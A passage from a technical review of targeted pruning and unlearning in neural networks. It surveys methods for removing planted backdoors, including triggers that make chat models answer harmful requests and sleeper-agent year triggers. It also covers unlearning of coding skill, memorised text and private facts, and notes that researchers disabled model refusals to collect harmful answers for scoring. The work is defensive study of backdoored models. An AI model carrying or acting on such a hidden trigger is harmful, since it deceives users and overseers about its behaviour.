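Finally, setting a changed weight to zero is not the same as undoing the change. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, restoring the old value takes away 0.03, while pruning takes away 0.83, including whatever the weight did before. The first-order estimate for restoring it is

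−(w_after − w_before) · ∂ℓ/∂w

which uses the size of the movement in place of the size of the weight. This combines the two approaches: movement provides one factor, and the gradient on examples of the behaviour still has to provide the other. Without the gradient, movement cannot single out one of several new behaviours.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Successful pruning shows that the behaviour depended on the removed weights, at least at its original strength, while a successful graft shows that certain changes are enough to produce a skill when the rest of the model is already in place.

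Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights B-TAP finds are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. When they kept those weights and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed. A harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the subject, and the preservation step deliberately excludes the weights that provide these because other behaviours need them too. B-TAP therefore finds the weights that the behaviour does not share, or shares least, with the preserved examples.

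The claim that the top-ranked weights are necessary for the behaviour also has limits. Removing lower-ranked weights reduced harmful responses too, so removing different sets of weights can weaken the same behaviour. And if the behaviour becomes less frequent but does not disappear, the model can still sometimes produce it without the removed weights.

A graft is also not sufficient on its own. The 8,500 weights that Panigrahi and colleagues copied worked only because more than 99.9% of the model kept its earlier values. When the researchers instead set the unselected weights to zero without retraining, the model failed to perform the task even when the mask kept 90% of the weights.

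## Removing backdoors planted in training

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

Backdoors are a clear test of removal because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they know exactly what should disappear and can produce it by adding the trigger. After applying a removal method, they measure the model's *attack success rate*, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and its *clean accuracy*, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A good method brings attack success close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Researchers usually withhold the trigger from the removal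 method and use it only to measure the result, since someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger either.

### Removing quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on an earlier observation that triggers activate neurons that are almost silent on normal inputs. If those neurons do little else, a defender can find them without ever seeing the trigger:

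1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and keep removing the next quietest neuron until accuracy has dropped by a set amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The pruning went through three phases. Removing the first neurons had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. Next came the neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and attack success collapsed when 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, with clean accuracy still close to its original level. After that, pruning began to remove neurons needed for clean inputs. A defender cannot see when attack success collapses, so the procedure uses clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

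Liu and colleagues tested the method on three networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and road signs. A certain pair of sunglasses caused the face network to identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern caused the speech network to classify each digit as the next one. A sticky note on a road sign caused the third network to misclassify the sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after Fine-Pruning | Attack success, before | After fine-tuning only | After Fine-Pruning |
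|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% → 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% → 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Road signs | 84.9% → 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Pruning without fine-tuning left attack success at 0%, 13% and 35%, and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Fine-tuning without pruning worked only on faces. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean input has a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves its weights unchanged and the backdoor survives. Pruning removes these neurons, and fine-tuning then restores the lost clean accuracy. The road-sign result looks worse partly because any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

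### Removing neurons that are easy to disturb

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons in a different way. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down a little, and chose the changes that did the most harm on clean images:

max L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

Here L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and each neuron has its own δ and ξ. The limit ε was 0.4 in the main experiments, so a neuron's weights could change by up to 40%.

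Backdoored networks made more mistakes under these changes than a normal network. In most of these mistakes, the network predicted the attacker's chosen label, even though none of the images contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron is nearly inactive on clean images but becomes active if its weights and bias grow slightly, making the network respond as if it had seen the trigger.

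Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this into a removal method. It gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values to minimise

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst small disturbance, which lowers the mask values of neurons that are easy to exploit. With α at 0.2, Wu and Wang ran 2,000 steps, then zeroed the weights of every neuron whose mask value fell below 0.2 and left the other neurons unchanged, with no fine-tuning. The method needed only 500 clean images because the ResNet-18 they used has only 4,810 neurons to mask, compared with 11 million weights.

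These are the averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning with large steps | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| ANP | 92.5% | 1.2% |

ANP reduced the attack success rate to below 1% on five of the six attacks and to 4% on the sixth. Fine-Pruning did well against some attacks but left a 65% success rate for one that blends random noise into the whole image.

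The disturbance makes ANP selective. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without it, removing more than 5% of the neurons still disabled the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell considerably. A longer search for the worst disturbance did not always help. With ε at 0.4, the noise attack still succeeded 31% of the time after a ten-step search, compared with 0.5% after a one-step search. Wu and Wang think the longer search made too many ordinary neurons look suspicious.

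### When normal and planted behaviour share neurons

Both methods assume that the backdoor sits in a small number of neurons that the network hardly needs for normal inputs. If a neuron is used for both the backdoor and normal inputs, removing it lowers accuracy and keeping it preserves part of the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested their assumption that clean and triggered inputs activate different neurons by using networks in which both activated the same ones. Pruning alone failed on these networks. In the face network, it did not weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had already fallen below 23%. Adding fine-tuning still reduced attack success to zero for faces and speech, and to 37% for road signs. Fine-tuning can change the shared neurons because clean inputs activate them.

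Backdoored networks can use some of the same filters for clean and triggered images even when nobody designs them that way. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) measured how much deleting each filter of several backdoored image networks raised the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered images. Deleting some filters raised both losses.

They also retested the two older methods on ten attacks, again with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Attack success averaged 60% after Fine-Pruning and 14% after ANP. The ANP results ranged from about 1% on several older attacks to 77% on one that manipulates the network's internal signals. Results also depend on the implementation. Both papers tested an attack that uses a faint wave pattern as its trigger, and its success rate after Fine-Pruning was 24% here but 0.3% in Wu and Wang's experiments. A low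 attack success rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work elsewhere.

### DeCNIP and language models

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) developed DeCNIP, a pruning method for backdoored language models. Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a backdoored language model may write a whole harmful answer. In their experiments, the backdoors made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding the trigger made the internal signals for a harmful request in the middle layers more like those for a harmless one.

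DeCNIP does not need the original trigger. It first searches for a short string that has a similar effect. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and bear little relation to the planted trigger, but they produced harmful answers about as often. The method then runs the model on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the string added, and compares the average activity of each MLP neuron. If a_normal is the average over the first two groups and a_trig is the average with the string, it selects a neuron when both of these conditions hold:

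a_trig − a_normal > η and (a_trig − a_normal) / a_normal > λ

The thresholds η and λ ensure that the change is large both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's usual activity. For the up- and down-projection matrices, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average activity changes sign by more than η. In total it selects about 0.1% of the neurons.

Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor. This is not strictly pruning, because the weights do not become zero. Li, Han and colleagues give the factor as 0.01 in their list of settings and 0.1 in a later test. In that test, very small factors badly damaged the models' other abilities, so the models appear to need even these few neurons for normal requests.

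The main experiments tested five models and four kinds of backdoor on 712 harmful requests that the method had not used. The table shows average attack success with the original triggers. It includes two of the seven baselines: the compression method Wanda, and safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of safe behaviour.

| Model | No defence | Wanda | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
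|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, DeCNIP reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%. The paper's figures for the strings that DeCNIP found are less reliable, because the main table gives 0.01% for Qwen3-8B but the detailed results average 2.08%.

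Five other baselines left average attack success between 31% and 52%. Two of them prune attention heads. One comes from *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), which compared six ways of choosing heads without knowing the trigger. In that comparison, gradient-based scores worked best against triggers hidden in sentence structure, while two other methods worked better against triggers hidden in writing style. In the DeCNIP experiments, either kind of head pruning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, from 6.4 to about 3, compared with 6.2 after DeCNIP and 5.0 after Wanda.

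DeCNIP clearly beat safety fine-tuning only on the two Llama models in the table. On the other three models, both methods left attack success at about 3% or less. The set-up also gave DeCNIP some advantage, because the harmful requests it used to find neurons came from the same collection the researchers used to plant at least two of the four backdoors. None of the seven baselines shrinks an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of neurons matters.

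It is also unclear how specific the removal is. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried three similar searches on backdoored models. The searches never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. If DeCNIP's strings are also general jailbreaks, the method may work partly by making the model harder to jailbreak by any means, which would be useful but is a broader change than removing one backdoor.

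*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits weights without pruning them. It represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's internal signals. That direction overlapped with the ones that control refusal, so removing it outright made the models less safe. The method therefore removes only the part of the backdoor direction that refusal doesn't use. Across six attacks, backdoors succeeded less often after this method than after the other defences compared, with little loss of safety or ability.

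### Was plain magnitude ever competitive?

Pruning by weight magnitude alone occasionally removed a backdoor, but it was not a competitive baseline overall in any of these studies. The original experiments on Fine-Pruning and ANP did not include it. The fullest test on language models is in *CROW* (2024), which proposes a defence that trains a model so that its internal signals change only slightly from one layer to the next. *CROW* used magnitude pruning as a baseline against two kinds of backdoor, one that made the model write with a particular sentiment and one that made it refuse ordinary requests. The results are averages over five attacks.

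| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Magnitude pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sentiment | 33.2% | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal | 84.1% | 63.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Sentiment | 57.2% | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Refusal | 90.1% | 66.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sentiment | 53.3% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusal | 85.3% | 58.1% | 1.7% |

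(The paper prints 92.1% for the undefended Llama-2-7B refusal models, but its individual results average 84.1%.)

The averages don't show how much the results varied between backdoors. In Llama-2-13B, magnitude pruning cut the attack success rate of one refusal backdoor from 91% to 1%, but raised it for five of the other nine backdoors. The improvements in Mistral came from pruning that also made the models much less capable. The average MT-Bench score of the models with refusal backdoors fell from 5.2 to 2.8.

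One of the five attacks imitates "sleeper agents", models that behave differently when the prompt mentions a certain year. Magnitude pruning reduced the success rate of the refusal version from 55% to 42% in Llama-2-7B, from 93% to 60% in Llama-2-13B and from 58% to 46% in Mistral.

Li, Jiang and Yi's measurements on image networks suggest a reason for these poor results. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally for normal images, probably because they hold extra weights for detecting the trigger. Removing the smallest weights first would therefore tend to leave the backdoor filters in place. Removing the largest first is also unreliable, since some of the more advanced attacks produced backdoor filters with small weights. They therefore considered both a filter's weight size and its usefulness on clean images. With their method, attacks still succeeded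 4% of the time on average in the test of ten attacks.

Recent work on language models tends to use Wanda as the pruning baseline instead. *Lethe* (2025) and *BackdoorLLM* (2024), for example, apply it at 50% sparsity. On ordinary text, Wanda gives a low score to a weight whose input is strong only when the trigger is present, so it can remove even a large weight of this kind. This is similar to the idea behind Fine-Pruning, but applied to single weights.

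*BackdoorLLM* tests the same five refusal attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat as *CROW*, with the same starting success rates. Wanda reduced average attack success from 84% to 27%, compared with 63% for magnitude pruning in *CROW*, although the two papers may not have removed the same share of weights. Wanda also raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. It was much less effective against backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, reducing average attack success only from 96% to 86%. With the year as the trigger, attack success fell from 55% to 3.5% when the planted behaviour was refusal, but only from 99% to 81% when it was harmful compliance. Earlier experiments showed that pruning alone can weaken a model's refusals, so some of the remaining harmful answers may no longer depend on the trigger.

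Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their backdoored models, which have from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They removed attention heads, MLP layers or single weights, which they chose by magnitude or at random, and measured general ability by MMLU accuracy. They expected the backdoors to fail before general ability declined, because a short round of fine-tuning should plant a behaviour in fewer places than long training on varied text does.

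For backdoors that suppress refusals, removing half the attention heads reduced attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to 44%, losing around two fifths of its margin above guessing. Removing half of the individual weights reduced attack success to 2% but left MMLU accuracy at about 30%, close to guessing. A model that damaged may be unable to write a useful harmful answer even if the backdoor is still there. Hughes and colleagues do not report separate results for removal by magnitude and random removal, so readers cannot tell whether removal by magnitude worked better.

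Backdoors that changed the sentiment of the model's answers did not fail before its general abilities did. Removing half the heads or MLP layers reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, and general ability fell by a similar proportion. At 90% sparsity, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy was no better than guessing. Another language model classified answers as strongly negative or not, and it may have misclassified some of the broken text. Even so, the result at 50% sparsity suggests that a planted behaviour can be spread through a model as widely as its ordinary abilities.

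## Removing knowledge and skills

Besides backdoors planted by attackers, people want to remove things that a model learned from its ordinary training data, such as a private phone number, a copyrighted passage or the ability to write computer code. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it acts as if it had never learned them. The most reliable way is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but this takes far too much computation for large models, so researchers look for approximations that take less. An unlearning method usually receives a *forget set*, with examples of what to remove, and a *retain set*, with examples of what to keep. In targeted pruning, these are the pruning set and the preservation set.

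### Comparing a neuron's activity on two kinds of text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole neurons to find out how far one skill can be separated from the rest. They scored each neuron by a ratio:

score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

Here I measures how active the neuron is on a set of examples, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The four versions of I tested were how often the neuron's output is positive, its average absolute output, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The choice sometimes made little difference, but the average absolute output worked most reliably.

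A neuron with an average output of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. Another with average outputs of 2.0 and 1.8 scores 1.1. The method removes the first neuron and keeps the second, which is more active on code than the first but nearly as active on other text as it is on code.

Rescaling a neuron's weights does not change the ratio (apart from the effect of ε), because both activity measures change by the same factor. However, like Wanda's score, the ratio cannot show whether a neuron makes correct code more or less likely.

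Pochinkov and Schoots scored the neurons on samples of 100,000 next-token predictions, removed the top 2%, scored the remaining neurons again and repeated this up to 50 times. Rescoring matters because other neurons can take over the function of those removed. Ranking the neurons only once, in the original model, worked about as well at first, but after heavy pruning the model sometimes got better at code again as more neurons were removed.

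### How separable coding was

The experiments covered three families of language models (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) with about 125 million to 7 billion weights, as well as RoBERTa and two image transformers. The main test was to remove the models' coding ability while keeping their performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which the researchers had filtered most of the code.

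In OPT-6.7B, pruning that lowered next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled. The pruning was clearly selective, but a doubling of perplexity is serious damage, so removing most of the coding ability also badly damaged the model's general performance.

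Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, presumably because programming in different languages takes much of the same skill. Bird recognition separated well from recognition of other objects. In another image test, pruning reduced accuracy on pictures of rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

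Next-token accuracy on code partly measures whether a model can predict brackets and indentation, so Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or the ability to handle text in that format. Selectivity was slightly higher when they ignored the 50 most common tokens, which suggests that the loss went beyond punctuation.

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned neurons that were more active on toxic comments than on civil ones. In GPT-2 Large, the share of generated comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In LLaMA-2 7B, removing 0.5% of the neurons in both the MLPs and the attention layers reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. Removing another 0.5% raised perplexity above 100,000. They suspect that this second round deleted neurons with very large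 outputs, which would fit the later discovery of super weights. The jump in perplexity shows that comparing neurons' activity on toxic and civil comments does not reliably protect the neurons a model needs for everything.

### MLP neurons and attention neurons

The same study compared neurons in the MLP (feed-forward) layers with neurons in the attention layers. An attention neuron here is one of the numbers that a head gathers from other positions, just before the output matrix is applied. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

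| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

MLP neurons were more specialised in every model except Pythia. Removing whole attention heads was much less selective than removing single neurons. In a separate test with a different accuracy measure, removing heads gave gaps of 15 to 19 points, compared with 35 to 38 for single attention neurons and 39 to 66 for MLP neurons.

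Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread skills over more neurons, but the results suggest that it makes neurons more specialised. This inference is weak because there are only four models and they differ in many other ways. The advantage of MLP neurons may also depend on the task. When the researchers reversed the test, removing skill with general text and keeping skill with code, some methods of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random.

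### Making a network sparse before it unlearns

*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses magnitude pruning differently, as a step before unlearning. It removes small weights without targeting what is to be forgotten, then applies a separate unlearning method to the sparse network.

The argument starts from gradient ascent, which tries to reverse training by raising the loss on the forget set. Reversing one example's training step is not enough, because that step moved the weights and so changed the gradients in every later step. For a single forgotten example, Jia and colleagues put an upper limit on the distance between the resulting weights and those of a network retrained without it:

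e(m) = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ₀)‖ · σ(m))

*m* is the mask, η is the step size, *t* is the number of training steps, θ_t − θ₀ is how far training moved the weights, and σ(m) is the largest curvature among the surviving weights. Pruning removes terms from the distance and can lower the largest curvature, so the limit on the error falls. But the error itself may not fall, and any distance tends to shrink when fewer weights contribute to it.

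The experiments give better support. Jia and colleagues removed 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 in one step, then made it forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A retrained network gets every image of the forgotten class wrong, so the target in the middle column is 100%. The last column shows the average difference from a retrained network across four measures, so zero is a perfect match.

| Unlearning method | Forgotten images misclassified, dense → sparse | Average gap in points, dense → sparse |
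|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 22.5% → 73.6% | 25.8 → 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% → 98.1% | 7.1 → 6.4 |
| Fisher forgetting (adds noise to weights) | 79.9% → 94.8% | 5.3 → 2.0 |
| Influence unlearning (estimates the effect of the deleted data) | 87.8% → 99.5% | 5.4 → 1.1 |

Fine-tuning gained most from sparsity and took 2.5 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. Gains were smaller when the network had to forget a random tenth of its training images, with the average gap for fine-tuning falling from 2.7 to 1.9. Sparsity also lowered accuracy. Even the retrained network's test accuracy was three points lower, and after gradient ascent, accuracy on the retain set was 87.7% in the sparse network, compared with 92.6% in the dense one.

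Iterative magnitude pruning kept test accuracy highest but did not help unlearning. Jia and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to retraining between rounds on all the data, including the part to be forgotten.

One backdoor experiment separates the effects of pruning and unlearning. Magnitude pruning alone left the attack success rate at 100% at every sparsity tested. Fine-tuning on clean data then lowered the rate, most effectively at about 90% sparsity, because pruning had made the network easier to change.

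### Unlearning in a network that is already sparse

If a company prunes its network before someone asks it to delete their data, that data may have influenced which weights the company removed. Ordinary unlearning cannot correct this, because the pruned weights stay frozen at zero. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose "un-pruning" in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*. This procedure gives the pruned weights new random values, runs an unlearning method on the full network, restores some of the largest of these weights and repeats. It then prunes the network back to its original sparsity.

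To show that the problem exists, Xiao and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity, once after training on all the data and once after training without 5% of it. The pruned positions overlapped by only about 58%. But two random masks at that sparsity would share about 60% of their pruned positions. If the overlap was measured in this way, the masks were no more alike than chance, and it is hard to believe that removing 5% of the data made them so different. Randomness in training is a more likely cause, and comparing two networks trained on the same data would measure its effect.

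Un-pruning also has modest results. Xiao and colleagues measured how far the weights were from those of a network retrained and pruned without the deleted data. At 40% sparsity, the distance was 19.06 before un-pruning. Afterwards, it was still at least 19.03 with four of the six unlearning methods, and 16.47 with the best method.

A *membership inference* test uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. Xiao and colleagues found that small changes in the mix of examples used to build the test could move its result anywhere between 0 and 1. Membership inference is one of the four measures in Jia and colleagues' average gap, so their results for misclassified images are more reliable evidence than that average.

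### Memorised text

Language models can recite passages from their training data word for word. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026), pruning attention heads stopped most of this recitation, although the method did not use memorised passages to choose the heads. It gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. The table counts passages that a model continued correctly for 32 tokens. The results for random pruning are averages over five selections of the same number of heads.

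| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Passages recited, unpruned | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recited, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recited, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity, unpruned | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
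| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

Removing random heads stopped nearly as much recitation as removing the chosen ones, or more, so the choice of heads mattered mainly for keeping the model fluent. Exact recitation is fragile, like reasoning over many steps. At 95% accuracy per token, a model gets 32 tokens in a row right only about 19% of the time. A passage also counts as forgotten if one token changes, so the model may still reveal most of it. The perplexity figures come from the same kind of text that guided the pruning, which may explain why perplexity improved slightly, and they provide little evidence about other abilities.

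*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning for ordinary compression, either per layer or globally, reduces memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) finds that, in small models trained for memorisation tests, pruning neurons or weights suppressed recitation but substantially lowered accuracy, especially in mathematics.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, explain why memorisation and mathematics might suffer together. They prune combinations of weights instead of single weights. Their method rewrites an MLP matrix W in new coordinates, sets some of the coordinates to zero and converts the result back:

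C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

Ŵ = U_G (M ⊙ C) U_Aᵀ

U_A contains the main patterns in the matrix's inputs, and U_G contains those in the gradients at its outputs. Each coordinate pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and the product of their strengths is an estimate of the curvature. The mask M removes the coordinates with the lowest curvature.

The loss on one memorised passage may depend sharply on certain coordinates, but each passage uses different ones, so their curvature is low when averaged over a large sample of text. Mechanisms that many texts share still have high curvature after averaging. The method therefore needs no list of memorised passages, although Merullo and colleagues used some such passages to decide which layers to edit.

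Unlike the curvature method, BalancedSubnet targets listed passages. It learns a mask over individual MLP weights that raises the loss on a forget set and keeps it low on a retain set. Both methods raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 from 19.0 to about 23. BalancedSubnet cut exact recitation of the kind of passages used to train the mask from 99.9% to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations. With the curvature method, the model recited 3.4% of the first kind of passage and 16.1% of the quotations.

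This broader effect also damaged knowledge and skills that nobody wanted to remove. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem it repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Jin and colleagues' compressed models also lost facts before they lost the ability to use a text in the prompt.

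### Private and multimodal knowledge

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the activity ratio to models that read both images and text. Such a model may stop answering questions about a person when shown a photograph but still answer when given only the name. The method, MANU, therefore scores neurons on both kinds of input. The researchers tested it on models they had taught profiles of fictitious people.

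The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had to forget 10% of the profiles, show how quickly selectivity can disappear:

| Neurons pruned | Accuracy on forgotten people | Accuracy on retained people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

When MANU pruned 2% of neurons, the model lost about 11 points on the people it was meant to forget and 2 on the others. At 10%, it lost 14 and 12, so the extra pruning mostly removed knowledge the model should have kept. MANU still balanced forgetting and retention better than the other unlearning methods in the comparison, but the comparison did not include random neuron pruning.

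The score may also miss important neurons. Three of its four parts measure how differently a neuron responds to the two kinds of input. A neuron that responds equally to a person's photograph and name scores zero on all three, even if it is essential for recalling that person.

Another option is to find the important neurons and retrain them instead of setting them to zero. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, score each MLP neuron by averaging the gradient as its output rises in steps from zero to its normal value, which avoids the straight-line assumption behind the usual weight-times-gradient score. They then retrain the selected neurons and the attention layers to forget fictitious authors. In LLaMA-2 7B, exact answers about the forgotten authors fell from 85% to 20%, and those about retained authors from 86% to 78%. Without the restriction to selected neurons, the same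 retraining lowered these figures to 10% and 72%, so selection preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept but removed less of the knowledge meant to be forgotten.

### Does pruning target knowledge?

In their January 2026 survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck separate pruning from unlearning because pruning compresses networks and "does not selectively target knowledge". The evidence supports them for ordinary compression. Magnitude pruning left Jia and colleagues' backdoor fully working, and even when pruning attention heads stopped recitation, pruning random heads worked about as well.

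Pruning can weaken one skill more than others. Pochinkov and Schoots chose which neurons to prune by comparing two datasets, and coding ability fell much faster than general ability. Targeted pruning like this shares the selective aim in Lizzo and Heck's definition of unlearning. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) lists pruning as one of the four main strategies for unlearning in language models.

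Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods that locate and prune weights as suppression, meaning that the model may still hold the knowledge but no longer expresses it. Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour, but they did not test how much retraining would bring it back. In image generators, *Finding DoRI* (2025) shows that specially optimised inputs can still produce memorised images after pruning. Work on the relearning of removed concepts also gives reason to doubt that pruning erases knowledge from language models.

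### Why facts may be harder to remove than a style

The evidence for selective removal is better for broad skills than for individual facts. One likely reason is that facts share neurons. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each fact depends on 200 of them, chosen at random, any two facts share four neurons on average. Deleting all 200 neurons behind one fact then removes an average of 2% of the neurons behind every other fact, which may do little harm. Deleting the neurons behind 50 facts removes about 64%.

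Real facts share neurons, though they do not use them at random. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which most of the neurons that seemed responsible for one memorised passage also seemed responsible for others.

A style of response is easier to isolate than a set of facts because many different examples can show the same style. If a model flatters users about history, medicine and cooking, the weights behind the flattery score highly on all three subjects, and averaging the scores reduces the influence of weights that matter for only one. The facts in a forget set may have little in common except general recall mechanisms, which the model needs for every other fact. A retain set also cannot list everything else the model knows, so damage to unlisted facts can go unnoticed. The same pruning method should therefore work less well on facts than on a style.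 A control experiment on factual knowledge would test this prediction and complement the work on harmful responses.

It is also hard to check whether a method has found the right weights, because nobody knows where a normal model stores a fact. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the private details of fictitious people in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and restricted training on each group's details to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used three unlearning methods, none of which prunes, to try to remove the details of half the groups, and measured how well the changes to the weights identified the ones assigned to those groups. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

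For email addresses in the smaller of the two models, the best method scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights scored 0.915. The best method still suppressed the addresses almost as well. A method that stops a model from revealing a fact therefore may not have changed the weights that store it, and this is also true of pruning.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine what the model memorises to chosen weights from the start. To make those weights safe to prune, developers would also have to keep other knowledge out of them. In this experiment, the chosen weights continued to learn from ordinary text, so setting them to zero would have removed much more than the private details.

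## Removing harmful responses and emergent misalignment

Chat models learn to refuse requests for both racist propaganda and instructions for breaking into an email account, though the two draw on different facts. A model may also produce both in partly the same way. If so, harmful answers are more like a style than a set of facts, and pruning should be able to separate them from the model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues tested this with B-TAP, the method described earlier, which removes the weights that most influence one behaviour and spares those that matter for ordinary text.

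### The models and the data

Orgad and colleagues pruned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. To score the weights, they needed examples of harmful answers, which these models usually refuse to give. The researchers therefore disabled refusals in copies of the models and collected answers to 512 requests from the AdvBench dataset. They used 412 of the answers for scoring and the other 100 for choosing settings. The preservation set consisted of 412 ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to safety.

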